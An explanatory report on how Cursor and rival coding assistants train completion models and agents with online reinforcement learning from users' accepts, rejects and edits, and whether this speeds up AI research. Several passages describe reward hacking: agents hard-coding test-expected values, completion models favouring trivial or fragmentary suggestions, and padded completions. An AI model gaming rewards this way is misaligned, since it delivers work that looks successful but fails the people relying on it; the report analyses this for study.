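# Online reinforcement learning in coding assistants and the automation of AI research

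## How coding assistants are trained, and why their use might speed up AI research

A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps people write software. Some assistants suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. Others carry out a whole task from a request in plain English, such as a bug report. Both run on large language models, which companies improve partly through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model receives a score for each attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores usually come from prepared exercises. The company behind Cursor, a widely used assistant, also bases scores on how programmers respond to the model's code. It records those responses, retrains the model on them and releases a new version within hours.

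AI laboratories write a great deal of software, and they use coding assistants to write it. If customers' use makes an assistant better at programming, and better programming speeds up work on the next model, then commercial use contributes to AI research automation. This term refers to AI systems doing the work of developing better AI, including the engineering, the experiments and the choice of what to try.

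Cursor launched in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025), and in October 2025 it released Composer, a model for carrying out whole programming tasks. In April 2026 it announced a partnership on model training with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, in July. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026) gave the price as $60 billion. On 30 November the product became Grok Build but kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and commands, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor is still the clearer name, because the company published its training research under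 it and SpaceX already had another tool called Grok Build.

### From language model to coding agent

Every coding assistant starts from a language model, a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it source code. At each point the network predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A pretrained model given `def mean(numbers):`, the first line of a Python function, will already assign a high probability to a next line that adds up the numbers and divides by their count.

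A pretrained model is close to a completion model, which suggests the next edit while a person types. But programmers mostly work in the middle of a file, with code below the cursor as well as above it. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For instance, they can cut passages out of real files and train the model to restore them from the code on either side. Another kind of fine-tuning uses pairs of requests and good answers to teach the pretrained model to respond to instructions.

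A coding agent is a model that carries out a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only produces text, but some of that text consists of tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. The harness, the software around the model, executes each call and adds the result to the text from which the model makes its next prediction. If a user reports that `mean` crashes on an empty list, an agent might search the codebase for the function, run it on an empty list, get a division-by-zero error, edit the file and run the tests. Each step depends on the request and the results of all earlier steps. The whole sequence, from the request to the final state of the files, is called a rollout.

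The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of one such model from start to finish. The team took Kimi K2.5, an existing language model with about a trillion weights, pretrained it further on a mixture consisting mainly of code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks and then applied reinforcement learning at large scale. To test whether the earlier stages affect the last one, the team gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned more reward at the end. Three copies of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the usual view that reinforcement learning builds on knowledge gained in pretraining.

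Cursor's agents now have more users than its completion feature, Tab. In March 2025, Tab had 2.5 times as many users as the agents. By April 2026, the agents had twice as many users as Tab, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Policy, reward and update

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training assigns each action a number, called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase it. Suppose a programmer has just typed `def mean(numbers):` and pressed Enter, and the completion model has only three options. It can suggest dividing the sum by the count, which is correct, suggest dividing the sum by 2, which is right only for lists of two numbers, or show nothing.

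In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is higher than the reward for showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The table applies these rewards to the three options, using invented probabilities and acceptance rates.

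| Action | Probability before | Chance of acceptance | Average reward | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the count | 50% | 60% | 0.35 | 54% |
| Divide by 2 | 30% | 10% | −0.15 | 27% |
| Show nothing | 20% | none | 0 | 19% |

The last column comes from a policy gradient, the family of methods that Cursor and most developers of language models use. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the core of it as

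Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇θ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely in future, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

A common choice for Ψ is the reward minus the policy's average reward. In the example, that average is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × (−0.15) + 0.2 × 0, or 0.13. The correct suggestion earns 0.22 more than average, so its probability rises. Showing nothing becomes slightly less likely, because its reward of zero is below average. The figures assume a step size of 1 and a separate adjustable score for each action. A real model has no such separate scores. It uses the same weights for everything, so training on one programmer's file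 also changes what it suggests in other people's files, sometimes for the worse.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights that engineers can test or release. If the company releases the updated model in the table as its next checkpoint, the user responses it has already collected become slightly out of date, because users were responding to the old version's suggestions. Data are on-policy when they come from the version of the model being trained, and the policy gradient formula strictly holds only for such data. As Lambert explains, developers can partly correct for this by multiplying each old example by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, about 1.08 for the correct suggestion above, and capping the effect of that ratio so that no single update goes too far. This works while the two versions are close, but it cannot supply users' responses to suggestions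 that the old version never made. To collect those, the company has to release the new checkpoint to users, which is why Cursor's releases come hours apart.

### Simulated and online reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning for coding agents involves no users. In simulated RL, the model attempts tasks that developers have prepared in a copy of the working environment, and automatic tests usually judge the results. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a cycle in which the system draws a problem, generates a group of rollouts that attempt it and updates the weights according to the quality of the solutions. If the problem is the crash on an empty list and three of four attempts pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the group's average is 0.75. Each successful attempt then counts as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75, and the update moves the policy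 away from whatever the failed attempt did. Composer's actual reward also covers succinctness and coding style, and it penalizes habits such as making a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

Coding is unusually well suited to simulation, because a copy of a codebase on another computer behaves almost exactly like the original, whereas a simulated warehouse is only roughly like a real one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is harder to simulate the person who gives the agent its instructions and judges the outcome. For example, if a programmer reports that `mean` crashes on an empty list, a prepared test might require it to return 0, and an agent that makes it do so earns full reward. But the programmer may have wanted a clear error message instead, because an unnoticed zero could end up in a financial report. The tests don't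 capture that preference, but a real programmer reveals it by undoing the edit.

Online RL is reinforcement learning on real users' responses to the deployed model, repeated as new versions are released. Cursor also calls it "real-time RL". The company serves a checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks that the new version does no worse on a set of test tasks, and releases it. Converting reactions into rewards involves guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's method for completion, counts a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected when the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. A suggestion can therefore count as rejected just because the programmer was interrupted.

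Both kinds of training are open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a simulated task, an agent might write a function that returns the values the tests expect but fails on all other inputs. In online training, a completion model might learn to offer only trivial suggestions that people accept by reflex. Real users can catch failures that a fixed test misses, because people who need working software tend to complain when it does not work. But a complaint improves the model only if it affects the reward or reaches an engineer who can change the reward.

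### Two expectations about where AI's effects will come from

Some people expect AI's large effects to come first from automating AI research inside the laboratories that develop it. These laboratories have the strongest models, often months before anyone else, and the hardware to run many copies of them. Their work is done almost entirely on computers, and many experiments produce a numerical result within hours. Any improvement can go straight into the next round of research. If the gains are large enough, progress might accelerate even while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed, a scenario known as a software-only intelligence explosion. On this view, customers matter mainly as a source of money, and the important use of the models, released or not, is internal use for the laboratory's own engineering and research.

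Others expect the large effects to come from wide use across the economy. A model changes little in a hospital or a factory until people there have fitted it into their work, which takes time and many separate adjustments. On this view, models also need to learn from deployment experience, which is information about their performance that comes only from their use on real work. Much of what a job requires appears in no textbook, and nobody outside the job could write an exercise that contains it. A laboratory that kept its best models to itself would miss most of this information, however fast its internal research ran.

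Coding is a special case because the customers' work resembles that of the AI laboratories. A programmer's corrections to a data-processing script might help a model write the code that trains language models, while a nurse's corrections to discharge notes might make it more useful in other hospitals but would do little for that code. The overlap has been growing. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that developers increasingly use agents to run long commands, monitor experiments and analyze data, which are also a large part of an AI researcher's work. The same process that improves coding assistants through wide use could therefore also help automate AI research.

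### The argument in four premises

The argument that software engineering is the field where experience from real use feeds directly into automating AI research needs four premises:

1. The use of coding assistants yields a signal that improves models.
2. The signal adds something that simulated training does not supply.
3. The skill gained is one that AI research needs.
4. Developers then use the improved models to build their successors, so the gain compounds.

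The first premise is the easiest to test, because a company can compare the model before and after training on users' responses. Cursor has reported gains from this training for both Tab and Composer. The premise is also easy to overstate. Semafor judged that Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Old sessions can supply examples for fine-tuning and ideas for new exercises, but they are not on-policy data for a model built later, because that model did not generate them.

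The second premise is a comparison, so testing a model before and after online RL cannot settle it. The model might have improved just as much if the same effort had gone into better exercises. Exercises can become more like real work. Cursor built its in-house test suite, CursorBench, from tasks in its own engineers' sessions. The median task description in CursorBench is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares with CursorBench. Exercises can therefore include some of the vagueness of real requests, but it is unclear how much remains that only a live user can supply.

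The third premise moves from training to the nature of research. Fixing `mean` and speeding up a training run both require programming, but deciding which training run should get a month of scarce hardware requires a different skill. Rewarding a model for code that users keep may not improve that skill at all.

The fourth premise also requires the company that gathers the signal to build new models with the improved assistant, or to pass the benefit to someone who does. Cursor at least partly meets this condition. Truell and Asif write in *Meet the new Cursor* that agents now produce most of the company's code, and according to InfoQ, 35% of its merged pull requests (changes accepted into the shared codebase) came from autonomous cloud agents. Neither figure measures how much agents speed up the development of the next model.

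Even if better coding assistants speed up the research that improves them, the gains may shrink with each round. Suppose an improved assistant makes research 10% faster, the faster research leads to a further improvement worth 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. The total speedup would level off at a little over 20%. For progress to keep accelerating, each round has to produce about as much gain as the last, even as the easy improvements run out. Online RL could make a real contribution to AI research without meeting that condition.

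## Learning from accepted and rejected code completions

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often, nobody could guess what the user will type next. A programmer who has typed `def` and paused might be about to write any function, and even a smarter model could not predict which one. Jackson and colleagues therefore wanted Tab to identify these cases and show nothing, because every wrong suggestion distracts the programmer.

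### Copilot's separate filter

An older solution leaves the completion model unchanged and adds a small second model that predicts whether a suggestion is worth showing. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, did this with a logistic regression on 11 inputs, according to Jackson and colleagues. This model multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score fell below 0.15, Copilot skipped the suggestion. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score was meant to predict the chance that the user would accept the suggestion, but its actual purpose is unknown.

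*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists the weights in the June 2022 version. Accepting the previous suggestion raised the sum by 0.997, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A digit just before the cursor lowered the score, presumably because programmers do not want help with a number that only they know. The other inputs, such as the programming language and the length of the document, are similarly crude, and none of them describes what the code does.

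De Moor and colleagues retrained a filter of this type on data from their own completion plugin and tested it with 34 developers for two weeks. It blocked 29% of requests, but the acceptance rate was 0.62%, compared with 1.42% without a filter. A larger filter that also took the code as input blocked 34% of requests and had an acceptance rate of 1.44%, about the same as with no filter. The comparison is rough because the plugin offered only single-line completions from small models, and rates this low leave at most a few hundred acceptances per group.

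*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a more successful filter, which uses only behavioral data such as typing speed and movement between files. Over four months, it suppressed 35% of calls to the language model, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Filtering alone probably cannot explain the whole increase, because acceptance would have risen only to about 28% if each call had produced one suggestion and users would have rejected every suppressed one.

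Jackson and colleagues trained Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, instead of adding a separate filter. Tab already forms a detailed internal representation of the code to write a suggestion, and they wanted the decision whether to make a suggestion to use that representation too.

### A reward with a threshold built in

Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user's chance of accepting it, p, is above some threshold t. It can get this behavior by giving an accepted suggestion a reward of 1 − t, a rejected one −t, and silence 0. The average reward for showing the suggestion is then

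p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(−t) = p − t

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Setting t at 0.25 gives the rewards in the earlier `mean` example, 0.75 and −0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so Tab does better to stay silent. The penalty for rejection is essential. If an acceptance earned 1 and everything else 0, showing something would never be worse than showing nothing, and Tab would learn to interrupt all the time.

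Tab never has to report p. Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns during training to estimate internally whether p is above the threshold. Training on the reward can also change the content of a suggestion, which a filter cannot do. If Tab replaces a suggestion that 40% of users would accept with one that 60% would accept, its average reward rises from 0.15 to 0.35.

*When to Show a Suggestion* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold for showing a suggestion according to the programmer's time. Suppose that checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, tidying it up after acceptance takes another 3, and writing the code by hand takes 15. If the chance of acceptance is p, the programmer spends an average of 3 + 3p + 15(1 − p) seconds when the suggestion is shown and 15 seconds when it isn't. The two are equal at p = 25%. In general, ignoring the wait for the model, the break-even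 chance is the checking time divided by the difference between writing time and tidying time.

The formula is hard to apply because companies do not know these times for a particular suggestion. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from usage records, their best model did little better than always guessing the median. The threshold is therefore a product decision, and users disagree about where it should be. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, an account of a competing completion model, reports that some customers found a model too aggressive while others found it not bold enough, so Cognition let each user choose how aggressive the model should be.

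The threshold can also depend on length. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more, but Jackson and colleagues do not give its formula. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) gives one for ordinary text such as messages. A suggestion of L characters earns (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts it and −αL − β if not, where α represents the effort of reading each character and β the effort of looking at the suggestion at all. The average reward is positive when the chance of acceptance, p, is above α + β/L. With the paper's default values, a single character needs a 19% chance of acceptance and a 20-character suggestion only about 8%, because a long suggestion saves more typing.

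In simulations with an idealized user who accepts every correct suggestion, Chitnis and colleagues found no evidence that reinforcement learning made typing faster than a fixed threshold did. They recommended studying more realistic users. Cursor trains on real users, so it doesn't need to simulate their behavior.

### The policy gradient and the need for fresh data

The update rule given earlier handles one action at a time. The policy gradient theorem states that averaging such updates over the model's own behavior gives the direction that raises the average reward, J:

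∇θ J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s) ]

- s is the situation, here the state of the user's code and the position of the cursor.
- a is Tab's action, either a particular suggestion or silence.
- R(s, a) is the reward, which depends on whether the user accepted.
- ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is, as in the earlier rule, the direction to move Tab's weights to make that action more likely.
- E is the average over the situations that users are in and the actions that the current Tab takes in them.

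The logarithm corrects for how often each action appears in the data. Without it, adding up the gradients would give common actions too much weight. The gradient of the logarithm is the plain gradient divided by the action's probability, which cancels this effect. Cursor can apply the formula without a theory of how programmers decide, because its servers record the situation and the action, standard software computes the gradient, and the user's keystroke supplies the reward.

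Old data bias the result because the average must be taken over the current model's actions. Suppose Tab used to show a poor suggestion half the time, training has since cut this to 10%, and the suggestion's average reward is −0.15. The old version's records contain the suggestion five times as often as the new version would show it, so an update computed from them pushes against it five times too hard. The excess can also suppress similar suggestions that users want. Cursor cites this risk of overshooting as a reason to use fresh data when training its coding agent too.

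Cursor avoids most of the problem by updating its model quickly. At the time of the 2025 post, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, it received 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

The volume matters because each response carries little information. RLinf points out that a user of a completion model gives one verdict on one suggestion, so there is no group of attempts to compare, as there is in simulated RL. If a suggestion has a 26% chance of acceptance, roughly 7,700 responses are needed to establish with reasonable confidence that the chance is above a 25% threshold. A company with 40,000 requests a day would need about two years to collect what Tab collects in one step.

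RLinf's open imitation of the method lacked enough users, so its developers had a language model score the completions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training software works but does not show how valuable real users' responses are.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Cursor released the retrained Tab model on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

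Cursor did not publish the acceptance rate, but if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, the new model would make 790 suggestions and users would accept 303. Rejections would fall by 30%, from 700 to 487. Programmers would get about as many useful suggestions as before with fewer interruptions, so most of the measured gain comes from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

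Filtering out suggestions can raise the acceptance rate nearly as much. Mozannar and colleagues built a filter from data on how 535 programmers at Microsoft responded to Copilot, and tested it on past sessions. The programmers had accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 253 of those 1,000, including about 13 that the programmers had accepted. That leaves 212 acceptances among 747 suggestions, so the acceptance rate rises by about 26%, close to Cursor's 28%. But the filter loses 6% of the accepted suggestions, while Tab lost none. Tab's suggestions may therefore have improved slightly as well as become less frequent, though a comparison between different products and users is only weak evidence of this.

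GitHub obtained a similar pattern without using accepts and rejects as a reward. It first trained a model for a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, using editing sessions recorded by staff volunteers. It later added reinforcement learning in which a large language model graded suggestions against written criteria. It also added training examples in which the right answer was to make no edit. The table compares GitHub's three 2025 updates with Cursor's. The last column is the product of the two changes, assuming equal numbers of opportunities to make a suggestion.

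| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November updates look much like Cursor's. But in April, GitHub's model made more suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them, which is better evidence that the content improved. GitHub used customers' responses to choose between finished models. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the May version. This way of learning from users is much slower than updating a model every two hours, but it produced figures of the same size.

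Some of the benefit does not require a better model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which Microsoft kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals per user fell by 22%. Replacing the model and adapting the editor to it reduced dismissals by 10%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The amount of accepted code that users kept did not measurably increase.

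Cursor's result is evidence that users' responses can train a deployed model, but only weak evidence that the model became a more capable programmer. Cursor did not publish a test of whether the new Tab could write code that the old one could not, or report the amount of code per accepted suggestion. More acceptances would not necessarily mean better scores on such a test. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) notes that users may prefer readable code, or suggestions that stop at a natural point, while standard tests mostly check whether the code runs correctly. For an AI researcher, the new Tab probably meant fewer interruptions while programming, which is useful but far short of a model that can take over part of the research.

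### What an acceptance measures

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on the developer as well as the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. They could predict acceptance before the suggestion appeared, with 92% accuracy on a sample balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions. The most important predictors were the version of the editor and the share of past suggestions that the developer had accepted. Because developers differ in how readily they accept suggestions, the same suggestion can earn a reward of 0.75 from one and −0.25 from another.

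A programmer's state of mind also affects whether they accept a suggestion. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the usage records alone, and 84% of the time with the labels added. Much of what looks like a judgment on the code therefore depends on when the suggestion appeared. Averaging over millions of users reduces this noise, but it cannot remove a systematic bias in the reward.

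The best-known bias favors short suggestions. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, so the chance that all five are right is 59%. Under the simple reward with a 25% threshold, showing all five at once earns an average reward of 0.34. Showing them one at a time earns an average of 0.65 per line, or 3.25 in total, although the programmer gets the same code and has to press Tab five times instead of once.

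Mozannar and colleagues looked for this effect in Copilot data from 2022. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to rank possible completions for 164 Python problems with known solutions. The candidates were the first token of the correct solution, the first two tokens, and so on up to the whole solution. When the model was given one to three lines of the solution as context, the completion it ranked highest ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. In these cases, a system that maximized predicted acceptance would have shown a fragment even though the complete answer was available. However, the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may themselves have been short, and nobody trained a completion model on its scores. The result also does not apply directly to Cursor,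 whose reward accounts for size.

Companies met the same problem in practice. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favor large numbers of simple, short suggestions. Cognition notes that a model can reach an excellent acceptance rate by making one obvious suggestion an hour. It therefore held the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the amount of code that users accepted. Cognition reports that characters per prediction rose by an average of 54% with no change in the acceptance rate.

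Programmers also accept completions before they have tried the code. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers through their later edits. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or gone. The sample contains only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so the rates for all accepted code may differ.

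A suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance clears the 25% threshold and earns an average reward of 0.05. But if Tab users soon deleted the same 31% of what they accept, the chance that they keep the suggestion would be only about 21%. Counting deletions as rejections would then make the average reward negative, so Tab should not have shown the suggestion. The reward can also undervalue suggestions. A programmer may reject one but be reminded by it of a function's name, and the reward gives no credit for that help.

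One remedy is to wait and measure how much of the accepted code users keep. GitHub now tracks this along with the acceptance rate, and reported 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate for a completion model it released in 2025. But waiting delays the reward, which conflicts with the need for fresh data, and favoring more code can make completions too long. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add penalties for them. Reward hacking is a larger problem for coding agents, which have many more ways to earn a reward.

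### Other companies' completion models

Cursor is unusual in feeding live accepts and rejects back into a completion model. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, trained its Mellum model on pairs of better and worse completions, but used a language model to judge the pairs (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, *Mellum*, 2025). *NES* (2025) describes rewarding a model for matching the edit a developer made next. This method uses records of past edits and doesn't require showing suggestions to developers, but it penalizes good suggestions that the developer didn't think of.

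Cognition used reinforcement learning for Windsurf's completion model and tested the results on Windsurf's users, but it does not describe using their accepts and rejects as the reward. Windsurf (2026) promises in its terms of service never to use customers' autocomplete content to improve generative models, though it may use the content to train discriminative models, which classify text instead of writing it. Those terms would allow a filter like Copilot's but probably not Cursor's method.

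The closest parallel to Tab comes from Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes recording developers' edits, training a reward model to predict what they want, and using that reward model to train the completion model. The data came from Augment's own staff and from users who had opted in. Because the completion model learns from the reward model instead of directly from developers, Augment does not need to release a new version every few hours. Dong reports that the method improved accuracy on an internal test by about as much as doubling the size of the model.

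Augment Code later reported that learning from behavior had helped less than two of its other improvements. It raised the model's win rate against the preceding version by 1.3%, while a better base model raised it by 1.5%. The largest gain, 2.6%, came from showing the model the programmer's recent edits, which gave it more information about what the programmer was trying to do.

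## Training coding agents on users' responses

After Tab, Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Users ask Composer for work in words and can't accept or reject the result with a single key, so Cursor has to infer whether they approved of it from what they do next.

### Late verdicts on long actions

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fix the crash in `mean` and makes the function return 0 for an empty list. The programmer may undo the edit at once, ask for an error message instead, or keep the edit and find a false zero in a report three weeks later. The programmer may also write "thanks" and then fix the code by hand. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users while in service, suggests learning from users' actions because someone who gives up politely still doesn't buy the product. But some actions, such as returning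 an item, come long after the conversation, and behavior is also a biased signal.

Even a seemingly clear outcome can be hard to attribute to the agent. A pull request may fail to merge because no reviewer had time, or may merge because a colleague fixed the agent's mistakes first. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) compares critics (models that score an agent's work) trained to predict either whether a pull request merges or what fraction of the agent's code survives in the final merged change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the survival critic scored 0.69 and the merging critic 0.58, although the survival critic had fewer labeled examples. Because the critics predicted different outcomes, the result shows that survival is easier to predict from the agent's work, but not that surviving code is better.

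Once the company has a verdict, it must decide which of the 40 steps deserve it. This is the problem of credit assignment. For a rollout of T steps that earns a single reward, the policy gradient update is

Δθ ∝ Ψ · [∇θ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇θ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇θ log π(a_T | s_T)]

The same Ψ multiplies every term. If the programmer rejects the edit, all 40 steps become less likely, including finding the right function and running the right tests. Sensible steps also occur in sessions that end well, so over many sessions their increases and decreases roughly cancel, while the harmful step becomes less likely overall. Longer rollouts require more sessions for this to happen. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward.

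As with completions, an agent normally makes only one attempt at each request, so a rejected edit may reflect a poor attempt or just a hard request.

Most developers who learn from users avoid some of these difficulties by training offline. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on reward design for coding agents, says developers usually extract signals from old logs and use them in a later round of training. It also argues that user feedback is especially valuable as on-policy data. Cursor built its system to keep that advantage.

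### Five hours from session to release

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a cycle that produces a new Composer checkpoint about every five hours. Cursor's software first logs how users respond to the agent in the editor. Data pipelines then collect billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and turn users' responses into rewards.

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits that Composer makes. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the harness, which are probably similar to those it uses in training. One is the keep rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to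 the next feature counts as a sign of satisfaction, and pasting a stack trace, the error report a program prints when it crashes, counts as a sign of dissatisfaction. Both measures can mislead. A user may move on because the feature wasn't worth another attempt, and a stack trace may come from a bug that predates the agent's work.

The training system next calculates how to adjust all of Composer's weights. Jackson and colleagues describe the objective as noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

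Before release, the new checkpoint goes through regression tests, which check that it hasn't become worse at things the old one could do. They include CursorBench, whose tasks range from finding bugs to planning and code review, according to Epoch AI. Such tests can catch serious damage but not a slight decline. Cursor warns that small differences between CursorBench scores may not be statistically meaningful. A correctness score would also miss many changes in manner, such as asking the user too many questions.

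If the results are acceptable, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Their sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

### Small gains, reported without error bars

Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, the version before Composer 2. An A/B test gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time. They reported three changes, and the last column of the table shows what each would mean under an assumed starting value.

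| Outcome | Reported change | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% | From 60% to 61.4%, or one more edit in every 73 |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | From 10% to 9.7%, or one fewer in every 320 sessions |
| Latency | −10.3% | From 60 seconds to 54 |

The starting values are assumptions because Cursor published no base rates. It also left out the number of users and sessions, the length of the test, the error bars and the number of checkpoints between the versions compared. The percentages are ambiguous too, since +2.28% could be a relative change or a change in percentage points. The table uses the relative interpretation.

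A rough calculation shows how much data such a result needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates near p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group in the test needs about

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

sessions. If 60% of edits persist, a relative change of 2.28% is a difference of 0.0137, and n is 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0137², or about 20,500 sessions per group. Rarer outcomes need more. If 10% of sessions contain a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting the 3.13% reduction takes about 147,000 sessions per group.

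The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but those by one person in one codebase are far from it. Suppose each user contributes 20 sessions, and the outcomes of one user's sessions have a correlation of 0.1. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 59,500. Usage is also very uneven. According to Cursor, the most engaged 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens in a recent four-week period. A few thousand heavy users could therefore decide the result of a test that seems to cover many more people.

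Cursor has enough traffic to meet these requirements. At an assumed 100,000 tokens per session, two groups of 20,500 sessions would use about 4 billion tokens, and a single training cycle collects billions. So the reported gains are probably real. But Cursor can't verify each release this way. If ten successive checkpoints had contributed equally to the 2.28%, each would have added about 0.23%, and detecting a change that small takes 100 times as many sessions, or about 2 million per group. Cursor releases individual checkpoints based on the regression tests and can measure only their accumulated effect.

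Meta has published a similar experiment and included the statistics that Cursor omitted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions from Meta AI users. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. A moderately trained version raised the rate by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. A more aggressively trained version raised it by 28%. The confidence interval for the moderate version is too narrow, because the researchers assigned users to versions at random but treated every prompt as independent. Correcting this could easily move the lower end below zero.

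Cursor's gains from online RL are about as large as those from a useful software feature. In an earlier Cursor experiment, described by the conference organizer AI Engineer, letting the agent search a codebase by meaning raised code retention by 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Turning the search off led to 2.2% more follow-ups from dissatisfied users. Online RL may have an advantage because Cursor can repeat it several times a day, but the company has not shown how the gains accumulate over months.

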